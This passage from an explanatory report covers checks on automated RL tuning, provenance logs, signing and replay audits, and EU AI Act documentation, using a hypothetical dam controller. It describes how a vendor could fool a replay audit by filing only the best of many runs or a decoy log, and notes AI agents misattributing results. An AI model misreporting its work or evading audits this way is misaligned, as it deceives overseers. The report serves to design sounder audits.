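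The results also fit a simpler explanation, that each of the four edits reduced the error by about 0.02 metres. Together they would account for the whole difference, but each reduction would fall far below the 0.13-metre threshold. The threshold is this high because it is based on the baseline's scores, which varied by 0.26 metres. The accepted configuration's scores varied by only 0.007 metres. Repeating the removals with a threshold based on the smaller figure could distinguish the two explanations.

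The same coarseness also keeps the software from flagging edits that made things worse. It flags an edit if resetting it improves the result by at least 0.13 metres, but the accepted policy had only 0.10 metres of error left, so no edit could be flagged. Docking has the same problem, with a threshold of about 0.78 and a score of 0.38.

For docking, only the edits to the number of demonstrations and the length of training proved necessary. A configuration with just those two edits still passed by about five standard deviations, met the target and satisfied the safety requirement on every seed tested. The learning rate edit had also seemed necessary when Jain and Linares estimated the noise from fewer seeds, but not when they used ten.

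Removing one edit at a time can miss edits that substitute for each other. Suppose longer training and a higher learning rate would each be enough to produce the improvement. Undoing only one of them has no effect, so both look unnecessary. AutoResearch therefore drops all the apparently unnecessary edits together and retests the configuration. That test can reveal a problem but can't identify which edits caused it, and trying every combination of nine edits would mean testing 512 configurations.

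*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* adds each edit alone to the original system. This method has the opposite weakness of missing edits that only work together, but it detects edits that can substitute for each other. It can also expose harmful edits. In that study, an optimiser had kept one edit that lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points when tested alone.

Neither method covers settings the agent didn't change. The safety filter was decisive for docking, but the removals did not test it because the agent never changed it. Its importance is clear only from the random trials.

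### Limits of the method

The agent could only adjust settings that people had listed, within ranges they had fixed. Both accepted policies used the maximum of 256 demonstrations, and the docking network had the maximum width, so better values may lie outside those ranges. Meituan's agents could also change rewards and training code, which gives them more to discover but leaves far more to test.

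The solver provides a known optimum with close to zero error, so readers can tell that 0.101 metres is nearly as good as possible. Jain and Linares also kept only starting points from which the solver could succeed. A dam operator has no such solver. She could still use the acceptance rule, because it requires only a baseline, but she couldn't tell from it how much better a controller could be.

The rule would also be harder to pass in RL. ARLO's three tuned HalfCheetah policies averaged 3,700 points, with a standard deviation of about 800, so a new method would have to gain roughly 1,600 points, or 44%, to pass. Three policies give only a rough estimate of this variation, but a user with similar results would need very large gains or a less demanding rule.

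The checks can require more training runs than the search. For docking, the search took 23 runs, while the checks took at least 42: ten for the baseline, 20 for the two leading candidates and at least 12 for the removals. If each run took a day on one computer, the checks would add at least six weeks. That may be reasonable for a spacecraft, but nobody is likely to do 42 runs as large as Meituan's.

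Jain and Linares ran the agent once per task, so they can't show that another search would find an equally good configuration. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two data-analysis tasks. New agents with access to the same kind of feedback matched the original result in 9 of 30 attempts on one task and 16 of 30 on the other. An auditor will therefore probably find it easier to reproduce a policy's performance from its recorded settings than by running the agent again.

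### What a non-expert could read from the result

A mission planner with no training in machine learning could understand the main rendezvous result, which is that the spacecraft finishes about 10 centimetres from its target, compared with 4 metres for the baseline. She could also understand that more demonstrations and longer training produced most of the docking gain. The accepted docking policies never entered the zone, so their average score of 0.38 is a distance in metres. She could read in the proposal log what the agent expected from each change and compare it with the score, though she would need help to judge the reasoning.

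Other figures could mislead her. Jain and Linares report that the docking configuration was "strict-feasible" on ten seeds out of ten. That label requires docking in only 80% of tests, so each policy could have failed to dock from up to 25 of the 128 starting points. A policy that stayed out of the zone in all 128 tests could still enter it on about 2% of flights. The margin of 5.2 standard deviations isn't evidence that this risk is lower, because it measures the improvement over a baseline that could barely dock.

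She would also need to know which network was on board the spacecraft. The ten seeds produced ten different networks with the same settings, and the checks are used to approve those settings. Jain and Linares don't describe a digest that would link the file on the spacecraft to one of those runs.

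## Replayable training logs: what they prove about a policy

An engineer would need a record to link the network file on board a spacecraft to one of MIT's training runs and to everything that run used.

### A provenance graph for one policy

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general format for such records called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three kinds of item that make up a record. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as a dataset or a trained network. An activity, such as a training run, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, such as a person, an organisation or a piece of software, bears some responsibility for what happened. A minimal graph of these items for the dam operator's controller might have six links.

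| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Controller file (entity) | was generated by | Training run 7 (activity) |
| Training run 7 | used | Lake simulator, version 2.1 (entity) |
| Training run 7 | used | Reward program, version 3 (entity) |
| Training run 7 | used | Settings file, including the seed (entity) |
| Training run 7 | was associated with | Tuning software (agent) |
| Tuning software | acted on behalf of | Dam operator (agent) |

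An auditor starts at the controller file and follows the links back. The last row may surprise the operator, because under W3C's definition whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome, even if software chose every value in the settings file, as it did here.

The words "fixed features" matter in RL. W3C points out that a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge may count as two entities. Similarly, a reward program edited halfway through training needs two entries, each linked to the part of the run that used it. A run supervised by agents like Meituan's would need a new entry for every change of recipe.

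PROV also distinguishes between using something and deriving something else from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it, the painting doesn't normally derive from that paint. Likewise, a training run can load a dataset and then filter out every record in it.

The format only provides a vocabulary. Someone could fill in all six rows from memory, or make them up.

### What trackers and signatures cover

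Experiment trackers collect much of this information automatically, including settings and code versions. MLflow, a general-purpose machine learning tracker, can also save several checkpoints from one run, give each its own identifier, and link a score to the checkpoint and dataset used to produce it. Such a link would have identified the checkpoint that produced Meituan's published scores, with no arithmetic needed.

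Trackers are weaker at recording how one item was produced from another. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that scientific work needs a further layer that relates inputs, transformations, simulations and outputs. According to *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, MLflow and four similar tools are not built to handle preprocessing steps or the choice of features, which is the information missing from the record of ARLO's dam controller. That paper's experiments use *yProv4ML* (2025), a library that saves a training history in the PROV format. People who already use MLflow can convert their records with MLflow2PROV, which, according to *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, combines them with the history of the code.

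By default, MLflow writes to an ordinary folder on the user's computer, and anyone who can write to that folder can change the record. For finished models, a digital signature can reveal later changes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the digest of every file in a model and signs the whole list with one signature.

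*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes three claims that a model's producer can sign. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that made it, and a property claim gives, for example, its score on a test. Each claim identifies the party making it. A valid signature on "this controller prevented 98% of floods" therefore proves that the vendor made the claim, but the operator still has to decide whether to believe it.

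In practice, signatures mostly cover integrity. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) reports that claims about a model's data, code and build environment are rarely tied cryptographically to the files they describe. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the Open Source Security Foundation's work on AI, explains in the interview *Signing the Future* (OpenSSF, 2026) that each signature file can currently hold only one claim. A model that went through many steps could need dozens of them. Version 2 of the format is supposed to combine these files.

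A signature also stops applying when someone converts the file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular collections of language models compressed to run on ordinary computers. None recorded the build environment of the compression software, such as the compiler and its arithmetic settings. For four of the collections, the published information was not enough to recreate any file of the main type tested. After Liu and Tsai worked out two missing details, they recreated seven of eight files exactly. A dam controller is much smaller than a language model, but a contractor might still compress it to fit an old computer in the gatehouse. The operator would then be running a file that the vendor never signed.

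### A hash chain with three entries

One early proposal for version 2 put each signed claim on its own line of a text file. Maruseac mentions a weakness of this design, which is that somebody could simply delete a line. A training log with millions of lines has the same problem, and a hash chain makes such edits easier to detect. Each entry's digest depends on the entry and on the digest before it:

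hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ entryₜ)

Here H is the function that computes the digest, and ‖ means that the two pieces are joined. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, whose digests are 256 bits long. This example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous digest by 31, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 17, and the entries are three daily releases from the dam.

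| Day | Release | Digest | Digest if day 1 is changed to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 567 | 572 |
| 2 | 55 | 632 | 787 |
| 3 | 30 | 622 | 427 |

If someone changes the first release to 45 but leaves the digests alone, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 572 where the log has 567. A more careful forger recomputes all three digests and produces a consistent log that ends in 427. The auditor can detect this only if she already has the original final digest, 622, from somewhere the forger couldn't reach. She also needs it to detect that the last day has been deleted, because the shortened log is still a valid chain, ending in 632. A vendor who wants the log to count as evidence should therefore send the latest digest to an outsider, such as the dam inspector, during training.

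### Replaying the recorded actions

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026; not the Liu who worked with Tsai) combined a hash chain with replay and applied both to RL. The software logs each state, the action taken, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended. To verify the log, a program restarts the simulator with the recorded seed, repeats the recorded actions, and checks that every resulting number matches the log exactly.

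Liu used two small control tasks, CartPole and Acrobot. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for at most 500 steps. Acrobot is the two-jointed arm from the tuning experiments. For each task, Liu trained policies with eight seeds and three variants of the training, with 300 episodes per run. The program replayed about 1.1 million steps of CartPole and 1.7 million of Acrobot, and all of them matched.

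Recording didn't affect the training. Networks trained with the program that monitored and summarised the log were byte-for-byte identical to those trained without it.

Replay is useful because it needs no training. If a vendor reports that a dam controller got through 20 simulated years without a flood, an inspector with the log and the simulator can check that the logged water releases had that result. She can't check logs from the real dam this way because she can't rerun the weather.

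However, replay tests only the simulator's response to the actions and doesn't run the policy, so the log would pass even if another controller had chosen the releases. Liu partly addresses this with a second log, which records the network's digest before and after each of the 7,200 updates per task. An auditor can compare the last digest of a run with that of the file the operator installed. To confirm that the logged experience produced those updates, she would have to repeat the training, which also requires the random states and the training algorithm's internal state. Replay doesn't recover either of these.

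### Why replay cannot show that the recorder was honest

Liu tested the chain by changing one reward in a copy of a log with 100,000 decisions, without recomputing the digests. The checking program rejected the copy at the first step. This change is the careless forgery from the dam example, so the test shows that the software works but provides little evidence about whether it would catch a determined forger.

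A dishonest vendor may not need to edit the log. Suppose the vendor trains 1,000 controllers, files the log of the best one and deletes the rest. Every entry in that log is true, the chain is intact and the replay matches, but the score has the full selection bias of a search over 1,000 candidates. The vendor could also train a second controller just to have a clean log to show. Liu acknowledges that replay cannot establish that the recorder was honest, and this limit applies equally to logs that the law requires companies to keep.

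Proof-of-learning is a proposal to supply some of the missing evidence by saving checkpoints during training. A verifier can then retrain parts of the run from these checkpoints to check that the model came from the claimed training run. Later researchers found ways to forge such proofs.

It helps if someone other than the vendor records the training runs. If the inspector's office hosted the simulator, for instance, its log would include all 1,000 runs, even if the vendor filed only some of them.

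### Six properties that do not imply one another

Liu argues that "auditability" covers at least six properties, and that a system can have some of them without the others. Several concern rules, which Liu extracts from the log so that people can compare descriptions of different policies. The method divides each of CartPole's four measurements into four ranges, which gives 4⁴ = 256 cells. If a policy pushed right at least eight times in a cell, and those pushes make up at least 70% of its actions there, "push right" becomes the rule for that cell. A cell with 15 pushes to the right out of 20 actions gets this rule. A cell with 12 out of 20 doesn't, because the share is only 60%, and neither does a cell with 6 out of 8, because it has fewer than eight pushes to the right.

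| Property | What Liu tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the hash chain is intact and the replay matches | Passed on both tasks |
| Lossless coding | Whether a compressed log expands to exactly the original | Passed, but the files were 8% to 10% larger than with ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | How often the rules offer an action in new episodes | 98.3% of decisions in CartPole and 95.7% in Acrobot, with all eight rule sets combined |
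| Behavioural agreement | How often two policies choose the same action in the same new state | 51.4% in CartPole |
| Composition quality | How well a policy built from all eight rule sets performs | 206 steps in CartPole, against an average of 331 for the original policies |
| Value-model reliability | Whether models that predict the return of each action are good enough to choose by | Failed on both tasks |

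Acrobot is the clearest example of how little the first property implies about the rest. All eight finished policies had flawless logs, but none completed the task within the 500-step limit when it always took its highest-rated action.

How well the combined rules performed also depended on how Liu built them. In Acrobot, they took an average of 443 steps when Liu built them from the actions the policies had tried during training, which were partly random. When Liu rebuilt them from the same logs using the actions the networks rated highest, the average fell to 142. Two auditors could therefore extract descriptions of very different quality from the same valid log.

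### Similar rules, different actions

Liu used the Jaccard index to measure how similar two rule sets are, dividing the number of rules they share by the number of distinct rules across the two. The index averaged 0.56 over all 28 pairs of CartPole policies and was 0.58 for the pair that Liu examined more closely, from seeds 11 and 29. The two sets in that pair had rules for 77 cells in common and recommended the same action in every one.

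Liu then collected 10,000 new states, half from each policy's own episodes, and compared the actions the two policies chose in each one. The actions matched 51.4% of the time. With only two possible actions, a coin toss would give 50%, and Liu calls the result indistinguishable from chance. The 95% interval, 50.5% to 52.3%, lies just above 50%, but the difference has no practical value, because always guessing the more common action of the policy that had produced the states would have been right 51.3% of the time.

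The policy from seed 11 kept the pole up for all 500 steps, the best result possible, while the policy from seed 29 averaged 131 steps, the worst of the eight. An auditor who had only their rule sets would have seen a large overlap and no contradictions. But it isn't very surprising that a good policy and a bad one act differently. Liu reports this comparison for only one pair, so nobody knows whether two good policies with similar rules would agree more often.

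Part of the explanation is that the two policies visited different states. Each policy varied the direction of its pushes in the states it normally visits, but pushed almost entirely in a single direction in the other's. In the 5,000 states that seed 29's policy had reached, it pushed each way about half the time, but seed 11's policy pushed in one direction in 4,994 of them. In the 5,000 states that seed 11's policy had reached, seed 29's policy pushed in the opposite direction every time.

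The rules are also coarse, because each cell covers a range of angles and speeds. Two policies can share the rule for a cell but choose different actions in many states inside it. Liu found that pairs of CartPole rule sets gave the same action in an average of 99.9% of the cells they both covered, and attributes this to the coarse grid, not to a shared strategy. The rules also summarise all of training, during which the network kept changing, whereas the comparison used the finished networks. A finer grid, or rules taken only from the finished policy, might predict behaviour better.

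Two controllers at the dam might both have learned to hold back water in a dry July and release it in a wet May, and their logs would support the same rules for those months. If neither spent much time with the lake nearly full, the logs contain little about what either would do at that level. One might open the gates early and the other might wait. An auditor can find out by testing both controllers in a simulated flood, which requires the saved networks, not just the logs.

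Extracted rules can look better while the policy gets worse. In one variant of the CartPole training, Liu made the policies obey rules extracted from their own earlier behaviour. Coverage rose for all eight seeds, from 48% to 76% on average. But the average score fell from 327 to 272, and all four policies that had reached 500 without the rules got worse. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from actions that the rules themselves had forced, so the evidence for them was largely circular. A non-expert watching the coverage figure would have thought her controller was becoming easier to describe, without noticing that the forced actions were raising the figure.

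### How far the results extend

Liu is the only author of this work, which covers two toy tasks, one grid and eight seeds. Liu wrote down the predictions before getting the results but didn't register them externally. The code, logs and checkpoints are public, with digests, so other researchers can check the calculations more easily than in most of the cases above. The general argument doesn't depend much on the exact percentages, because a log of past actions can't contain states the policy hasn't yet encountered.

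Replay on different hardware is untested, and this could matter more for larger systems. CartPole needs only a few lines of arithmetic per step, but rounding can vary between runs in a large GPU simulator, so an accurate log could fail a test that requires exact equality.

An auditor could accept small differences instead, but she would have to decide how small. Liu and Tsai studied this problem in compressed language models, where harmless rounding also changes the files. Their statistical test could tell rounding from random tampering when the tampering affected more than about 0.2% of the weights. It did not detect a targeted edit to one part of the model.

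## The EU AI Act and Reward Reports: what documentation must contain

Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the company responsible for an AI system classed as high-risk will have to document how it made the system, build in automatic logging, and keep the records for a minimum period.

The Act classes a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The second is when it has a use listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, law enforcement and border control. Annex III also lists safety components in the supply of water, so it could cover the dam.

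### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready.

| High-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| A use in Annex III, such as water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
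| A regulated product or its safety component | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| An older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

A system already in service when the rules start to apply stays outside them until someone significantly changes its design. A private water company that installs a dam controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without the required documents. Later rewriting the reward to penalise floods more heavily would probably be a significant change. Retraining with the same recipe after replacing a sensor is harder to classify, because the network changes but the design arguably does not. To argue that the design is unchanged, the company would need a record of the old recipe.

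### Whether the dam controller is high-risk

Suppose a water company in the Austrian Alps supplies several towns from a lake. Nobody on its staff has studied machine learning. An engineer gives an automated service a simulator and a reward function, and the service returns a controller that sets how much water is released each day.

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the draft's three conditions for infrastructure: the system must be a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and its user must be a "critical entity". Each member state designates its own critical entities, according to *Risk levels of AI systems*, a guide from the Austrian regulator RTR. The same controller would fall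 outside Annex III at a small company without that designation. McCann FitzGerald add that a critical entity need not reveal its status to its suppliers, so the provider of the automated service might not know that it was helping to build a high-risk system.

Assume that Austria has designated the company. Its lake supplies drinking water, so only the safety condition is in doubt. Under the amended definition, a component can qualify if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second criterion can include systems that seem unrelated to safety. The dam controller appears to meet both criteria, because its reward penalises floods and a bad release could flood the valley or leave the towns without water.

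The company couldn't avoid the rules just by calling the controller a "release optimiser". The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation, but the classification still applies if a failure would endanger health and safety.

However, the Act's introduction describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it or people, "but which are not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this would cover an AI system that closes an emergency gate but not the controller that runs the dam every day, although the controller could do more damage. The draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page support both this narrow reading and a broader one. A detector of heavy vehicles on weak bridges counts because it is an extra safeguard, "comparable to an emergency button".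 A system that adjusts traffic lights also counts, although it is much more like the dam controller.

The introduction helps courts interpret the articles but cannot override them, and the final Omnibus text is newer than the draft guidelines. A designated company's controller is therefore likely to be high-risk. It might not be if separate equipment kept every release within safe limits and guaranteed a minimum supply. The Commission excludes a system that forecasts electricity demand for this reason, since other equipment handles the grid's core safety functions.

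### Who is the provider

The Act places most duties on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. The water company is therefore the provider of its controller, even though software made nearly all the technical choices. It is also the deployer, the Act's word for the organisation that uses a system. If it had bought a finished dam controller under a vendor's brand, the vendor would have been the provider.

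This arrangement weakens the Act's transparency rules. Providers must make a high-risk system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, but here the company is both provider and deployer. The supplier of the automated service, which knows most about the search, is neither. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff, so the company must take measures to support their AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. It could therefore comply without having anyone who can judge the documents it signs.

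No outsider has to check those documents before the controller is put into use. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can need an outside assessment, so the company assesses the controller itself. The Omnibus created a category of expertise for assessors of AI systems that "learn from their environment", which is a fair description of RL, but those assessors would not have to review this controller. An authority could still demand the documents later.

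### What Annex IV asks for

According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes into service and keep it up to date. The documentation has to show authorities that the system meets the Act's requirements. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to create.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum that the technical documentation must contain. The table covers the items that depend most on how the company made its controller and shows what an automated pipeline could supply for them.

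| Annex IV item | What the pipeline can fill in | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Development steps and third-party tools | Stages, software versions, settings | Why the company chose this service |
| Key design choices, with rationale and assumptions | The choices, and the scores that decided them | A reason based on the lake and the valley |
| What the system optimises for | The reward formula with its weights | Why a flood costs as much as it does |
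| Computing resources | Processor hours and hardware | Nothing |
| Origin, selection and cleaning of the data | Digests, filters, missing values | Where the gauges were and who filled the gaps |
| Human oversight | Alarms and a log of manual overrides | Who may override a release at night, and when |
| Tests and results | Test logs and draft reports | The date and signature of a responsible person |
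| Suitability of the performance measures | The value of each measure | Why average return, or flood days, is the right test |
| Changes over the system's life | A list of versions and differences | Why each change was acceptable |

The rationale for a design choice is the hardest item to document. If an automated tuner tried 200 learning rates and kept the one with the best score, "it scored best" is a good reason, provided the documentation also includes the range searched, the test used for scoring and the number of candidates. An engineer who tuned by hand would probably have had no deeper reason.

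The same answer is much weaker for the discount factor. A tuner might select 0.9 over 0.99 because it gave a slightly higher average return over simulated years with little snow. Nobody at the company decided to ignore a flood three months away, so any reason the company wrote down afterwards would be made up. It would do better to retrain the controller with both values, test the results on years of heavy snowmelt, and document that comparison as the reason for its choice, even if the reason came after the fact.

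Only people can decide the reward weights. If the reward deducts 50 points for a flood and 1 point for each day of shortage, the controller will accept up to 50 days of shortage to avoid one flood. If the engineer accepted a suggested value of 50, the pipeline can print the number, but the company still has to decide whether it agrees with that trade-off.

Annex IV also doesn't mention random seeds, the number of candidates that the search rejected, or a digest of the finished controller, all of which an auditor would want. It requires the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, but the company could fill in every item and still be unable to link the file on the dam's computer to a training run.

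### Whether Article 12 reaches training

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". If that lifetime includes training, the company would need a log of the pipeline's search. If it begins when the controller enters service, a log of releases, sensor readings and faults may be enough.

Engineers have interpreted the article in two ways. *Record-keeping*, a technical guide, links it to experiment tracking, dataset versions and a run identifier that someone could use to reconstruct how a model was made. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes logs of events during operation.

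The wording on the European Commission's *Article 12* page suggests that the logging duty covers operation rather than training. The system itself must be able to keep the log, which is hardly possible before the system exists. The log is meant to make the system's "functioning" traceable in order to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after release, and help deployers monitor operation. Training records can help with all of these, so the guide's advice is sensible engineering, but the article probably doesn't require them. For a finished controller, the duty to describe training comes from Annex IV, which requires an account of the development and the test logs, but not a complete event log.

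The line is less clear for systems that keep learning in service. If the dam controller retrains itself every month, each retraining could amount to a substantial modification. Under the Act, these updates do not count as substantial modifications if the company describes them in its original documentation and assesses them at the start. If a service silently changed its algorithm between two updates, that change would not be covered by the plan in the documentation.

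### How long the records last

The law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the Act's retention rules in *CHAPTER III*. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system enters service. Azure Personalizer's history of 24 automatic runs would have covered only a small part of that period. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

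Six months is a short time to keep a dam's logs. If the controller holds back too much water from October onward and the valley floods in May, a company that kept logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted October's. It would struggle to argue that six months suited a lake with a yearly cycle, but the Act gives no figure for dams.

Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control. If the controller runs as an online service, the supplier may hold the logs, so the company needs a contract that lets it copy them.

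### What the company can demand from its supplier

The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out two ways to get information. One applies when a company changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, the water company might buy a general-purpose controller for factory tanks and adapt it to the dam. The original provider would then have to supply the water company with documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give it access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service might be enough.

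The other route suits the automated service better. A company that supplies tools, services or processes used in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The Act's introduction includes model training and retraining among the purposes of such tools. As worded, the statement that frees a supplier from the first duty does not free it from this one. However, a supplier could still refuse to serve dams at all.

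The water company could ask for the following before signing.

| Request | Annex IV item it supports |
|---|---|
| Every setting in force, including defaults | Key design choices |
| The software version used for each run | Development steps and third-party tools |
| The number of candidates, with their scores and seeds | Validation and testing |
| Known failures of the search | Foreseeable unintended outcomes |
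| Notice before the supplier changes the algorithm | Changes over the system's life |

Some suppliers disclose less than this by default. On Bedrock, a customer who tunes an open-weight model sees a learning-rate multiplier but not the base rate. The company could argue that it can't describe a key design choice without the actual rate. Its case for getting the seeds would be weaker, because Annex IV doesn't mention them and the supplier may call its search method a trade secret.

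The Omnibus strengthened the company's position by making a breach of either duty punishable by a fine, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies. Free and open-source tools are exempt from the written agreement, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A company that used ARLO could therefore inspect the code but not demand anything from ARLO's developers.

Supply chains may not fit these roles neatly. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a European think tank, describes real chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's categories. The automated service might rent computers from one company and use another's language model to write the reward. The water company would have a contract only with the service, so that contract would need to cover information from the other two companies.

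### Reward Reports

Annex IV requires documentation of what a system optimises for, but covers this in half a sentence. Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports around that subject, to supplement datasheets, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a trained model's intended uses and performance. An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), argued that neither format draws enough attention to the risks of choosing what to optimise, which matter especially in RL.

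*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) proposes a six-section document that its owners revise as the system and its surroundings change. The entries for the dam are invented.

| Section | What it covers | Possible entry for the dam |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Owner, dates and contact | The water company, in service since March 2028 |
| Optimisation intent | Goal, measures of success, known failures | Prevent floods first and shortages second; may store too much in a dry autumn |
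| Institutional interface | Who runs the system, whom it affects, how they can object | Towns and farmers downstream, with a way to challenge a release |
| Implementation | Reward, environment, algorithm and data | The full formula, the lake simulator and its limits |
| Evaluation | Tests and how far they apply | 20 simulated years, none with extreme snowmelt |
| System maintenance | When to review, what triggers a review, past changes | Every autumn, and after any overflow |

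The last section distinguishes a Reward Report from a description written once. Suppose farmers notice that the controller releases water more steadily than its predecessor, and plant crops that need more water. Demand rises, and because the controller takes recent demand as an input, it starts storing more water, which leaves less room for a flood. Nobody has changed its settings or its network, so a version history would have no entries for that year. A team reviewing a Reward Report would compare its expectations with what happened, and could record that the old balance between floods and shortages no longer suits the valley.

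Annex IV also requires a plan for monitoring performance after release. But the Act's technical documentation is for authorities and official assessors. The people living below the dam have no general right to read it, whereas Gilbert and colleagues want those affected to be able to question the choice of goal.

The main published example of a Reward Report covers BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022 and planned to improve with feedback from conversations. The format suits such a system because users' reactions can influence how later versions behave, so a description written at launch soon becomes outdated. Other examples cover a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control. Because researchers, not Meta, wrote the BlenderBot report, it shows how to use the template but not whether a company would admit in writing that a measure of success had turned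 out badly.

Later uptake of Reward Reports seems mostly academic. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), which Gilbert co-wrote, recommends them for systems that do not use RL but take in data from their environment and pursue a goal set by their designers. There is little sign that companies have adopted the format for products in use. A company that publishes its failure modes gives critics and competitors useful information and gets no legal benefit in return.

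### Complete files that explain little

The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how well companies comply. Lawmakers acknowledged in the Omnibus that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, partly because standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

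The delay also increases the paperwork. A provider that follows harmonised standards can list them in its file, but without them Annex IV requires a detailed description of how the provider met each requirement by other means. A water company with no machine-learning staff would probably have to hire a consultant for this. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus mainly allowed more time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

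A language model could cut the cost by drafting the file from the pipeline's logs. This should work well for software versions, processor hours and settings, though a simple program could also copy these. Test results need more care, because a language model could attribute a real number to the wrong run, as the AI agents that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied often did. A drafting tool should therefore attach a run identifier to every number, so an inspector can check where it came from.

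Machine-written reasons are riskier. A language model asked why the pipeline chose a discount factor of 0.9 can easily reply that the value "balances immediate and long-term objectives", which would fill the space for a rationale but fit almost any RL system. A more useful entry would be "The tuner tried three values, and 0.9 gave the highest average return. No test included a year of heavy snowmelt." An inspector who read this would see a gap in the company's work and know what to test next.

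The Act gives companies little reason to prefer the second entry. Both look complete, and the second might lead to awkward questions. The requirement for signed test reports helps somewhat, since a named engineer may hesitate to approve a test she knows is inadequate. But she has to understand the test to know that, and the water company bought an automated service so that its staff would not need to understand such things.

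Still, without a legal duty, the company might get no records to sign. A small utility has little power to make a large cloud supplier reveal how its search works. If every customer with a high-risk system must have the same information, the supplier has a reason to build one export function for all of them. The cost per customer would then be small, and other customers could use the function too.
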